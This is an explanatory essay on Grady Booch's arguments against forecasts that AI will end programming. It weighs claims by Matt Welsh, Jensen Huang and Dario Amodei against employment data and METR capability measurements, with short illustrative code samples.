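# Grady Booch on AI and the Future of Programming

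## Who Grady Booch is and which claims he disputes

Grady Booch is an American software engineer, best known as a co-creator of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for showing a program's structure and behaviour. He also helped shape object-oriented design, in which programs are built from "objects" that each combine some data with the operations allowed on it. For example, a banking program might have an account object that holds a balance and offers deposits and withdrawals, so that the rest of the program never accesses the balance directly. In an interview transcript on Coconote, the host credits Booch with originating the term and practice of object-oriented analysis and design. His company, Rational Software, started in 1982 and IBM bought it in 2003, according to the notes for *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch*, an episode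 of the podcast Oxide and Friends. A machine-generated summary of the podcast lists him and two classmates as founders.

Booch was a Fellow at IBM, the company's highest technical rank, and turned to AI there. The Pragmatic Engineer, a podcast about software work, describes his focus at IBM as embodied cognition, the study of intelligence that senses and acts through a body. He has also worked on AI systems for a Mars mission, so he objects to the forecasts below as someone who has tried to build such systems. He retired on the last day of 2025, though several pages from 2026 still call him IBM's chief scientist for software engineering. He announced his retirement in February 2026 on an InfoQ podcast episode, *The Craft of Software Architecture in the Age of AI Tools*. In the text that Briefly reproduces, he added, "It's not like I'm really retired." He is writing books and making a documentary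 on the history of computing.

Since 2023, several prominent people in computing have made end-of-programming claims, which are forecasts that AI will make writing programs, learning to write them, or the profession of software engineering unnecessary. Booch rejects them all, arguing that software has always advanced by hiding lower-level detail and that writing code has only ever been part of an engineer's job.

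### The tools in question

Computers run machine instructions, which are small steps such as copying a number from memory or adding two numbers. Almost nobody writes these by hand. Programmers write code in a higher-level language such as C++, and a program called a compiler translates that code into machine instructions by fixed rules.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that its makers train on large amounts of text and code, and that produces text and code in response to instructions. Suppose someone asks one for a function that returns the average of a list of numbers. In the programming language Python, a typical answer would be:

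```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The code adds up the list and divides by its length. If the list is empty, it fails because it divides by zero.

With a coding assistant, a person directs each step, so in this case the person would have to notice the problem and ask for a fix. Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* traces these assistants from GitHub Copilot, which in 2021 mostly completed lines as a programmer typed, to newer tools such as Cursor and Replit, which turn a plain English description into a working program. A coding agent takes on the whole task with little step-by-step direction. It writes the function, runs it on several lists, reads the error message and corrects its own code. Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the World Economic Forum, calls this "closing the loop," meaning that the system acts, observes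 the result and adapts. Whether an empty list should give zero or an error message is a separate question that depends on what the program is for.

### Matt Welsh: most programs will disappear

Matt Welsh, a former Harvard computer science professor and Google engineering director, made the most radical claim early, in January 2023. In "The End of Programming", published in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional society for computing, he predicted that trained AI models would replace most software and that AI would write whatever simple programs people still needed.

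Welsh's forecast went beyond AI writing code on people's behalf, and he said that tools like Copilot only scratched the surface. An ordinary program is a list of instructions that a person can read. A trained model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted until the outputs are good enough. For example, an insurer could pay programmers to write rules for sorting claims, or it could show a model some well-sorted claims and have it sort the rest. With the model, neither a person nor an AI writes the rules. The engineer's work becomes a kind of teaching, which requires good examples, good training data and good ways of checking what the model has learned.

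Welsh's best evidence is the set of tasks that nobody knows how to write a program for. He told Communications of the ACM in 2025 that no one could write down the steps for summarising an article, not even a roomful of winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. LLMs do it every day. He compared the new way of working to asking someone to pick up a grapefruit at the shop, where you state the goal and leave the route and the choice of fruit to them. He argued more bluntly in the slides for a May 2023 talk, *Large language models and the end of programming* (Welsh, 2023), that computer science has always aimed at programs that humans write, maintain and understand, and that humans are bad at all three. He says fifty years of research on programming languages has not helped.

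Welsh made an exception for very specialised applications, and he admitted that nobody really understands how large models work and that formal proof cannot be applied to them. That drawback looks more serious than he allowed. A bank that must show a regulator why its software refused a loan has a strong reason to keep rules it can read. The coding agents of 2026 also produce ordinary programs, which supports his weaker claim that AI would write the code but, if anything, counts against his stronger claim that there would be little code left to write.

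### Jensen Huang: nobody will need to learn

Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that much of the AI industry runs on, so he has a commercial interest in people taking up AI. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, the United Arab Emirates' AI minister asked him what people should study and how they should educate their children. According to *Full Interview*, a transcript from the company Fireflies, Huang recalled that for 10 or 15 years almost everyone at such events had called it vital for children to learn computer science. He thought it was "almost exactly the opposite". He said the industry's job was to make computing technology "such that nobody has to program", with human language as the programming language. Nvidia published nearly the same words. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Jensen Huang says kids shouldn't learn to code*, is a little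 stronger than his remark, which was about whether people need to program.

Huang's reason is that AI gives more people access to computing. At the Milken Institute in May 2025, he said that about 30 million people know how to use the instrument the computing industry has invented, and the other seven and a half billion do not. He called this perhaps the greatest technology divide the world has seen. He added that probably only a handful of people in the room could program in C++, but all of them could program an AI, because it would accept whatever language they spoke, or a drawing. In Dubai, he had said that the people who stood to gain were those who understand farming, manufacturing, teaching or biology, and who until now needed a programmer to instruct the computer for them.

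He has kept to this view, but has clarified that coding is still a skill worth having. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2024, he grouped it with juggling, the piano and calculus as worthwhile but not essential to success, and said that anyone who wanted to learn it should, "because we're hiring programmers" (Moore, *Nvidia CEO says don't give up learning new skills*). At London Tech Week in June 2025, he said that the new programming language "is called 'human'", and that to get a program from a computer, you "just ask it nicely" (Shibu, 2025, *Nvidia's CEO Says It No Longer Matters If You Never Learned to Code*).

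Huang does not think the profession is ending. In 2026 he called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense" and said that the number of software engineers was rising, TechRadar reported. In May he argued that coding is the engineer's task, while the purpose of the job is to solve problems and spot new needs (Fortune, 2026). He added that the world's demand for code is nowhere near its limit: "We need a trillion lines of code written." By July he was saying that companies would hire more developers even if agents automated the writing of code (Fortune, 2026). Huang's view on jobs is close to Booch's, but they disagree about whether ordinary people, or their children, still have a reason to learn programming.

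### Dario Amodei: models will do the engineer's work

Booch replied most sharply to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At Davos in January 2026, the editor of *The Economist* asked Amodei whether he stood by a prediction that a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. Amodei described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next models. He said some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code themselves but let the model write it and then edited it. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition software, he began his forecast with "I think, I don't know", then said "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". That would be between July 2026 and January 2027.

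He then named things that AI cannot easily speed up, such as making chips and training a model, and stressed how uncertain it all was. Those caveats are about how fast AI can improve itself, so they do little to soften the forecast about engineers, which has its own hedges, "might" and "maybe".

Booch responded to a shortened version of the forecast. In early February, the host of The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering* (2026) introduced it as a prediction that software engineering "will be automated in 12 months", and Booch dismissed it with one rude word. This version omits the forecast's hedges and, more importantly, extends it from the tasks that engineers do today to the entire field.

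Amodei complained of the same confusion that month, in Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview. People had repeatedly misunderstood his forecasts about code, he said, and he set out a scale:

1. Models write 90% of the lines of code.
2. Models write all of them.
3. Models do 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
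4. Models do all of today's tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

In March 2025 he had forecast that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months, and people took him to mean that 90% of engineers would lose their jobs. "Those things are worlds apart," he told Patel. He also said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some of its customers. About seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research had doubted that it was true even inside Anthropic, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

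Amodei argues that engineers would still have work even if a model did all of today's tasks, because they could move up to managing and other higher-level work. But he expects the 90% fall in demand to come at some point. At Davos he said he could foresee Anthropic needing fewer people at the junior and then the intermediate level. He also said the labour market would at first lag behind the technology, but that the pace of change would then overwhelm people's ability to adapt. So the podcast host misstated the Davos forecast but came fairly close to what Amodei expects eventually.

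Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has made statements that support both sides. Willison (2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic was still hiring developers because someone has to prompt the models, talk to customers and decide what to build next. Ten days later Munis (2026), in *It's going to be painful for a lot of people*, reported his view that the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year. Perhaps only the title will disappear and the people will stay, which would be a much smaller change than software engineers going "extinct", as the headline put it.

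### What would count against each claim

| Who | What AI makes unnecessary | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh | Most programs, which trained models replace | Organisations keep running, and adding to, ordinary code |
| Huang | Learning to program, for most people | People without training cannot get dependable software by asking for it |
| Amodei | First the engineer's present tasks, later most engineers | Agents still need engineers for much of the work; later, demand for engineers holds up |

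These claims can fail separately. If companies hire more software engineers in 2027 than in 2026, that would count against Amodei's expectation about demand, but Huang predicted it, and Welsh could reply that the new engineers are training models. If agents take over all of today's engineering tasks, Amodei's Davos forecast will have come true, but the world will be full of programs, which would weaken Welsh's claim. If a farmer's home-made app loses a season's records, that is evidence against Huang's claim but has little bearing on the other two. The argument that engineering is more than coding applies mostly to Amodei, but its force is limited because his forecast already covers testing and memos as well as code.

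### Tim O'Reilly's middle position

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly took a milder view in an early 2025 essay, "The End of Programming as We Know It". He accepts that much of what programmers do today may become obsolete, but denies that programmers themselves will. Their work has changed this way before. The first programmers connected circuits by hand, their successors flipped switches to enter binary code, and then languages such as Fortran let most people avoid both. In the early days of the personal computer, every manufacturer needed engineers to write the code that drove its disks and printers, until Windows took over most of that work. Each time, software became cheaper to make, people wanted more of it, and the number of programmers grew.

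O'Reilly argues that if AI makes each programmer ten times as productive and opportunities for useful software grow twentyfold, the world will need twice as many programmers. The twentyfold figure is a guess, and if opportunities grew only fivefold, the world would need half as many. O'Reilly grants that employment starts to fall once demand is satisfied, but thinks programming is far from that point. He offers little reassurance about the transition, citing the economic historian James Bessen, who found that wages stayed flat or depressed for most of the first 50 years of the Industrial Revolution, partly because workers and owners took decades to learn how to use the new machines well. O'Reilly thinks the people now at risk are those in any job who don't learn to program with AI. This is nearly the opposite of Huang's advice, though if programming with AI just means asking for things clearly,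 the two may be recommending that people learn the same skill.

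## Booch's argument that software history is one of rising abstraction

Booch's main reply to these forecasts is historical. Programmers call the hiding of lower-level detail abstraction, and in Booch's telling, "the entire history of software engineering is one of rising levels of abstraction". His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Each rise in abstraction took over routine work that programmers had done by hand.
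2. It frightened the people who did that work, and the field grew anyway.
3. AI coding tools are another such rise.
4. So software engineering will change, and some skills will lose their value, but it will not end.

Someone can accept all of the history and still reject the comparison with AI, which is where the serious objections lie.

Booch held this thesis long before he used it against Amodei. Modeling Languages, a website about software design, lists it among the highlights of a keynote he gave in May 2015, years before LLMs could write usable code. In April 2016, Booch wrote in *It Is Cold. And Lonely* that the next generation of systems would be "taught instead of programmed", which would make them hard to develop, deliver and evolve. Welsh made much the same forecast almost seven years later and concluded that programming was ending, whereas Booch saw a new set of problems for engineers.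 The 2015 keynote shows that he did not tailor the thesis to AI. The thesis is also so general that almost any successful new tool could count as a rise in abstraction.

### Three golden ages

Booch divides software history into golden ages, each with its own main kind of abstraction. In the first, from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, it was the algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into a result. A payroll program, for instance, added up the hours, worked out the tax and printed the cheque. Algorithms suited the machines of the time, which mostly did mathematics and office paperwork and cost far more than the people who ran them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Booch thinks the age ended because customers wanted more software than the industry could produce at good quality, a problem known as the software crisis. Programs were also starting to run across several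 computers and respond to events as they happened, which is hard to plan as one long procedure.

The second age, from about 1980 to 2000, was the age of objects, which Booch helped start. Cheap chips had put computers on people's desks, and programmers needed a way to keep much larger programs under control. Booch admits that he and his colleagues overused inheritance, which lets one kind of object reuse the code of another. The age ended with the dot-com crash, but he describes objects as having become so ordinary that programmers stopped noticing them, not as having failed. The difficult work moved to combining large ready-made parts.

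Those parts define the third age, the age of systems, which Booch dates from around 2000. They include libraries, which are collections of reusable code, and platforms, which are services that other companies run and programs call over the internet. A programmer who needs two programs to exchange messages now picks a messaging service instead of writing one. Booch says AI joined this age some twenty years in, although the podcast episode's title credits the age to AI. There are now more libraries than anyone can learn, and AI tools help people use them. Booch, for example, had never used D3, a library for drawing interactive diagrams. He asked the coding tool Cursor for the simplest possible diagram, with five nodes, studied the code it wrote and then asked for changes.

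The boundaries between the ages are imprecise. The NATO conference that made the software crisis famous took place in 1968, in the middle of the first age. In late 2024 Booch placed the crisis at that age's peak, and in 2026 near its end. The older layers also remain in use beneath the new ones. In Coconote's *Insights on Software Engineering Evolution*, the transcript of the 2024 interview, he says the US tax authority still runs 1960s assembly code, on software that imitates the old machines, because some tax rules exist only in that code.

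In the same interview, Booch compared LLMs to the rise of distributed systems (software that runs across several computers) but thought LLMs mattered less. Distributed systems had forced engineers to rethink how they built almost everything, because messages can get lost and one machine can fail while the others keep running. He said this about a year before the models of late 2025, whose code the host of The Pragmatic Engineer said he was starting to trust. By February 2026 Booch was using Claude as his main tool and called the shorter distance between an idea and a working program "a breakthrough", though he still classed it as one more rise in abstraction.

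### One task at four levels

Suppose a shop wants to list its products from cheapest to dearest. In assembly language, which is machine instructions written as short words, a programmer might sort the prices by repeatedly comparing neighbours. One comparison looks like this:

```asm
    mov  eax, [rsi]      ; copy a price from memory
    mov  ebx, [rsi+4]    ; copy the price after it
    cmp  eax, ebx        ; compare the two
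    jle  next            ; already in order: leave them
    mov  [rsi], ebx      ; otherwise swap them
    mov  [rsi+4], eax
next:
```

The programmer decides where each number sits in memory, how much space it takes up and which part of the processor holds it, and still has to write the code that repeats this step and keeps each product's name with its price. In a high-level language such as Python, those choices about memory and the processor disappear:

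```python
for _ in range(len(prices)):
    for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
        if prices[i] > prices[i + 1]:
            prices[i], prices[i + 1] = prices[i + 1], prices[i]
```

The programmer still chooses the sorting method, and this one is slow for long lists. With a library call, the people who wrote the library have already chosen a good one:

```python
products.sort(key=lambda p: p.price)
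```

All that remains is to name the thing to sort by. The English version is "List our products from cheapest to dearest."

Someone still has to decide whether the price includes tax, whether a discount counts and whether sold-out products belong on the list. *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers*, in Communications of the ACM, makes an argument like Booch's and also uses sorting as its example. An AI model can write the sorting code, but someone must specify the records, the field to compare, the source of the data and the format of the result. That information is often scattered across documents or known only to the people who designed the system.

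These questions about the shop exist at every level. But a programmer who types `p.price` has picked one number in the shop's records, perhaps without thinking about it. A person who asks in English can leave the choice open, and the LLM will then make it.

### How far an LLM resembles a compiler

Booch compares today's tools to the first compilers. Assembly programmers insisted they could write more efficient code than any compiler could. In the 1950s some people even opposed subroutines, which are reusable blocks of code, because each use added two or three instructions. Better compilers and faster computers resolved these complaints about speed.

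The complaint about LLMs is that they don't preserve meaning as reliably as compilers do. If the source code sorts by price before tax, the machine instructions will too, every time, unless the compiler has a bug, so programmers hardly ever read what a compiler produces. An LLM has to fill in whatever the request leaves open, and it may do so differently the next time. Programmers call this non-determinism. An episode of The Pragmatic Engineer with the software designer Martin Fowler has a chapter on it.

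Booch answers that engineers already work from vague requests. One person describes roughly what a system should do and gives a few examples, and another turns that into code. He concludes that English is "a good enough programming language" for familiar, well-structured problems, provided that someone who knows the fundamentals can then nudge the result and clean it up. This is a sensible account of how to use the tools, but it compares the LLM to a colleague rather than to a compiler, whose output engineers aren't hired to clean up. The need for cleanup gives engineers a reason to stay, but it also weakens the compiler analogy, which was supposed to show why they would.

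Booch's own UML shows how hard it is to get from a loose description to exact code. He meant its diagrams as an aid to thinking and expected people to throw most of them away. After version 1.0, other people and companies wanted to generate programs from the diagrams, so they made the language far more precise, which also made it larger and more complicated. Booch calls this a profound mistake and dates UML's decline from it. This attempt to raise the level of abstraction went badly, and a history built from successes tends to leave such cases out. LLMs avoid UML's problem by accepting imprecise input, but the details missing from that input then have to be filled in by guesswork.

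A better answer to non-determinism, though Booch doesn't give it, is that the variation stops once the LLM has written the code. The result is an ordinary program, which the team can test and a compiler translates exactly. Two identical requests may produce different programs, but the shop runs only one of them. Any wrong guesses remain in that program, so if the LLM wrote it to include sold-out products, it will include them every time.

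The more serious objection is that earlier tools left higher-level decisions to people, while agents can now make some of them. A compiler could choose only machine instructions, so people still had to decide what program to write. An agent given the shop's request can choose the library, design the database, write the tests and ask whether prices should include tax. Agents now finish some tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Booch tells engineers to move up from programs to whole systems, but agents may be starting to take on that work too.

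Booch replies that the tools mostly repeat patterns that people have already used hundreds of times, especially in web applications, and that computing is far larger than that. As engineers automate familiar work, he argues, they move on to problems at the edges of the field. Communications of the ACM adds that engineers and architects will still have to supply the context, "at least in the short term", which is a large qualification. Both replies may be correct, but they depend on what the tools cannot yet do. The history of compilers cannot settle the matter, because compilers could not do the new work that engineers moved on to.

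### What happened to programmers' jobs

Booch is right that the field has grown over the long run. He says the first compilers worried only "a few thousands of people", while millions now face the same question. According to the Census Bureau, the number of IT workers in the United States grew tenfold between 1970 and 2014.

It is harder to say how much of that growth came from abstraction. Computers became much cheaper over the same decades, and Booch gives the US military much of the credit for early progress. He cites reports that one air-defence system, SAGE, occupied 20 to 30% of the country's software developers. msg's *History of software development* includes the abstract of one of his history talks, which mentions "technical, social, and economic forces" in each phase. If abstraction was only one of several causes, more abstraction does not guarantee another expansion.

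The growth also excluded people whose job was mainly to write code, whom US statistics count separately. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers work out what users need and design the software, while programmers write the code, though some developers do both. *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that there were more than 300,000 programmers in 1980, more than 700,000 at the peak in the early 2000s, and about half the peak number by 2025, the lowest level since 1980. Total US employment grew by nearly 75% over those 45 years.

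Part of the fall occurred because the census reclassified some programmers. The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?* points out that the census once put everyone in computing into three categories and by 2000 had about a dozen. But that can hardly explain the 27.5% drop that Rogelberg reports since about 2023. Data USA's *Computer programmers* also shows a recent fall, from 427,639 in 2018 to 297,506 in 2024.

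The official employment projections use a much lower count of programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* counts 121,200 in 2024 and projects a 6% decline by 2034, partly because companies will use AI for repetitive programming. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* lists 1,693,800 software developers in 2024, about fourteen for every programmer. This is roughly what Booch's thesis would predict, with fewer people turning designs into code and more people making the designs. The number of programmers also began falling long before LLMs.

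The latest official figures show developer jobs still growing, though the outlook has weakened. The earlier forecast, which O*NET OnLine carries, was for 16% growth between 2024 and 2034, to 1,961,400 developers. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 1,717,800 developers in 2025 and forecast 10% growth by 2035, to 1,892,600. That is almost 69,000 fewer developers than the earlier forecast, even though the new one ends a year later. The forecast growth is still well above the 3% expected for all occupations, and far from the 90% fall in demand that Amodei eventually expects.

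The totals combine losses among younger developers with gains among older ones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks employment at about 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Its July 2026 release shows that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by more than 20% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The number fell modestly among those slightly older and grew among the rest, rising by more than 20% for those aged 41 to 49. The sample only includes firms with five years of payroll history, so it misses any young developers whom start-ups have hired.

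The pattern extends beyond software. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the others. That leaves the exposed group about 19% behind (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from 15% a year earlier. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

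Economists disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) lists rival explanations, including higher interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and the after-effects of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had already argued against the interest-rate explanation in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), and by August they had added that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates the widespread use of AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. They do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. AI probably explains some of the fall among young developers, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

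Booch expects some people to lose their jobs, and in The Pragmatic Engineer he names two kinds of work at risk. One is work on the delivery pipeline, which tests finished code and gets it running on servers. He calls this "low hanging fruit" for automation because the work is messy and companies would gladly hand it to an AI agent. The other is building simple applications, such as basic phone apps, which customers can increasingly get by asking an AI tool. He tells the people affected to retrain and start worrying about systems, and he expects even greater demand for those who can manage complexity at scale.

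He does not say how many people he has in mind, or how someone at the start of a career could make that move. Building simple applications is a natural first job, so his concession may cover many of the beginners whom firms are no longer hiring. Those beginners would have learned to handle systems by doing such work. In late 2024 he told people entering the field, "Don't worry. Don't be afraid." The payroll figures since then support that advice much better for developers in their forties than for the beginners he was addressing.

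## Booch's argument that engineering is more than writing code

Programmers moved on to work that compilers could not do, but agents might be able to do it, so Booch's argument depends on what that work is. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that engineers try to build "reasonably optimal solutions" to problems with several competing forces, and that code is only one of the means they use.

### The forces an engineer balances

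Some of the forces are physical. Information cannot travel faster than light, so a program in London that needs an answer from Sydney will wait at least a tenth of a second, however well it is written. Others come from algorithms. Booch's example is the Viterbi algorithm, which mobile phones use to recover a message from a noisy signal. People knew the calculation was possible long before they knew how to implement it.

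Booch says people, money and the law also limit what engineers can build. He jokes that the ideal software team has nobody in it and the next best has one person, but some systems are too big for a small group and have to outlast the people who built them. He puts ethics above all of these. Software can track where somebody is at every moment of the day, and an engineer who knows how to build that still has to ask whether they should.

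These forces often conflict. A hospital's patient records might be safest with a backup copy in another country, but privacy law may forbid that, and a second site costs money. Every option has a drawback, and engineers can't test which one is right the way they can test whether a list is in order.

Booch calls the most significant of these decisions, the ones that shape a system, architecture, and he measures significance by the cost of change. "All architecture is design," he says in the Coconote transcript, "but not all design is architecture." An online shop can change the colour of its checkout button in a minute. But if it decides to identify customers by their email addresses, the warehouse, the accountants and the delivery company may all rely on those addresses five years later. Undoing the decision would then mean altering every record and persuading other firms to alter theirs.

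Booch thinks the care a project needs depends on its risk, its complexity and its "ceremony", by which he means formal procedure and accountability. A start-up trying out an idea is low on all three and can build its program by prompting an AI tool, while a missile system is high on all three. On Oxide and Friends he drew a similar line between disposable software, which costs almost nothing to replace, and durable software, where failure or change is expensive. His argument therefore offers much more reassurance to engineers who build durable systems than to anyone else.

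Booch's definition of architecture also implies that software will have less of it if agents make code cheap to rewrite, because fewer decisions will be expensive to change. An agent could rewrite the shop's whole program overnight, but it could not change the delivery company's records or the habits of the shop's customers. The decisions that remain expensive would mostly be those that tie the software to people and organisations outside it. Software architects would have fewer of these decisions to deal with than they have now, but they are probably the harder ones to automate.

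### What old code leaves out

One of Booch's examples is the US tax authority, which still runs assembly code from the 1960s. He says it has been trying to modernise since then, while the government makes new rules every year. He said of moves to new technology in general that "the code is the truth, but the code is not the whole truth". The code doesn't record why its programmers chose one design over another, and by now they may have left or died.

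Imagine that an agent has to translate a tax program containing these two instructions:

```asm
         CP    DAYSLATE,=P'45'    compare days late with 45
         BNH   NOCHARGE           45 or fewer: no charge
```

In Python, the agent might write:

```python
if days_late > 45:
    add_late_charge(taxpayer)
```

It could then run both versions on decades of old tax returns and look for differences. This suits agents because the old program supplies the expected answer to every test. This kind of work used to be much harder to automate. After joining IBM in 2003, Booch looked for ways to detect design patterns in old systems automatically, and he says the project "never went anywhere".

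But neither version includes the reason for the 45 days. Perhaps the law sets that limit. Perhaps the legal limit is 30 days, and a manager added 15 because the post was slow in 1967. Or perhaps 45 was a typing error, and clerks have corrected the results by hand ever since. The new system should keep the rule in the first case and probably drop the extra days in the second. In the third, if it copied the rule, it would repeat the error with no clerks left to correct the results.

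The agent could search the statutes and old memos and ask the staff. If nobody wrote down the reason for the rule and everyone who knew it has died, neither the agent nor a human engineer can recover it. Booch's line about the whole truth is therefore a weaker defence of the profession than it sounds. The tax authority still has to decide what the rule should be now.

Eunsuk Kang and Mary Shaw, software engineering researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, make a broader version of the argument. Shaw is a friend of Booch and influenced his ideas about architecture, so their agreement is not wholly independent. In *tl;dr*, Kang and Shaw (2024) point out that clients often cannot say what they want from a program until they have used it, and stress that engineers have to make assumptions about the world outside the machine. If those assumptions are wrong, code can meet its specification perfectly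 and still fail. In 1993 a Lufthansa airliner overran a wet runway and two people died, partly because the software allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning above a certain speed, and on the wet surface they slid instead.

They also cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems. However, an agent that has read thousands of accident reports might be quicker than most engineers to ask about wet runways.

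Ray Myers, chief architect at the company that makes the coding agent OpenHands, proposed a practical test of Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write essentially all code. In *The Many Ends of Programming*, Myers (2025) suggested that AI first replace the software in one mainframe, the kind of large central computer that many banks and governments still rely on. This is a good test because anyone who tries it has to deal with everything the old code leaves out.

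### His replies to Huang, Welsh and Amodei

Booch does not appear to have answered Huang by name. His closest reply is his remark that English is a good enough programming language "much like COBOL was". COBOL is a business language from around 1960 whose commands resemble English. The comparison is partly praise. When the host of The Pragmatic Engineer described an accountant who had ChatGPT write scripts for her team, Booch said, "I celebrate that." He expects people outside the profession to write much more software.

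But on Oxide and Friends he recalled that COBOL, too, was supposed to let business people write their own code and make programmers unnecessary. "Well, how did that work out for you?" he asked. So he agrees with Huang about small programs that one person uses, but disagrees about software that has to last. The COBOL story is weak evidence about LLMs, however, because COBOL required exact wording and offered no way to clarify what a user meant.

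Booch's most useful evidence against Welsh, who expects trained models to replace most programs, is his work on Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Nobody had documented Watson's design, so Booch spent several months with the team documenting it. He found a pipeline that combined a number of statistical systems. So trained models can replace the parts of a system, but someone still has to design how the parts fit together. Booch says this kind of design thinking matters again when people combine several LLMs with ordinary software.

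Watson can also be used against Booch's argument, because a single LLM can now answer the same sort of question without that pipeline. Training has made much of the design unnecessary, as Welsh would have predicted. But developers of today's agents again surround a model with ordinary code, such as search tools, tests and limits on what the agent may do.

In a February 2026 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, Booch called Amodei "profoundly wrong" and said he had "a fundamental misunderstanding as to what software engineering is", according to an automatic transcript. Booch accepts that AI will speed up some of the work, but he says that nothing Amodei or his colleagues describe deals with the decisions engineers face. He says they are automating the lowest levels, much as compilers did.

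He adds that Amodei leads a company that needs to make money, which is a reason to treat the forecast with caution but not evidence against it. That same month, on Oxide and Friends, he called Amodei "demonstrably wrong". This was premature, since the earliest date in the forecast was still five months away.

### Whether agents are learning to make these decisions

Booch thinks that people will keep using their judgment to choose between competing forces, and the notes for Brapodd's *Software architecture, human judgment, and AI's limits with Grady Booch* also describe human judgment as central to building durable systems. Amodei, by contrast, sees such choices as further tasks that models will learn, as they learned to code.

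Some of Booch's own statements support Amodei's side. He calls agents "great" at automating patterns, which are arrangements of software that people have used many times. He also says that many architects now mostly combine ready-made parts, and that Amazon and Microsoft publish examples of which services to use for each kind of system. If he is right about both, agents should already be able to do a good deal of ordinary architecture.

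Many of the forces are also publicly documented. An agent can look up cloud prices, privacy laws and the distances between data centres, and compare dozens of designs while an engineer sketches one. Agents could also help preserve the reasons behind a design, because a company can keep the instructions it gave an agent and the notes the agent made. Human builders often kept their reasons in their heads.

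The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is based on how long skilled people took to complete the same task. METR's original results showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would grow from one hour to eight in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the results with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially and that progress was becoming harder to measure. But a model still fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so someone has to be able to tell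 whether it has succeeded.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic, where AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

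Outsiders cannot easily check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed. If the finding is right, agents are contributing a lot to a real and difficult engineering effort, but we still don't know how many of the important decisions people still made.

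Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation resembles software architecture in that many designs are possible and no program can check which is good.

The likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check each attempt quickly. Architecture is much harder to check quickly, because a bad decision may cause no problems until someone tries to change the system years later. People learn from the same slow feedback, so this is a reason to expect slower progress, not a permanent barrier.

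The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the models' capabilities do. Even if an agent could translate the tax authority's entire system in a week, officials would still have to check the result, retrain their staff and avoid switching over in the middle of a filing season. This supports Booch on timing, but gives much less support to the idea that people will always make the decisions.

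### Amodei's forecast in December 2026

Amodei's range of dates began in July 2026 and ends in January 2027. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No compiler did anything like that, so Booch was wrong to say that AI companies were automating only the lowest levels.

But Amodei forecast a model that would do "most, maybe all" of an engineer's work "end to end". That work includes finding out what people need, choosing between designs and keeping a system running for years. With several weeks left, the forecast of "all" looks almost certain to fail. It is fair to say that models do "most" of the well-specified work that a computer can check, but nobody has shown that they do most of the work on the durable systems Booch has in mind. Munis reported a forecast from Claude Code's creator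 that the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of 2026. That is less than four weeks away, and the title is still in everyday use.

### Who answers for the result

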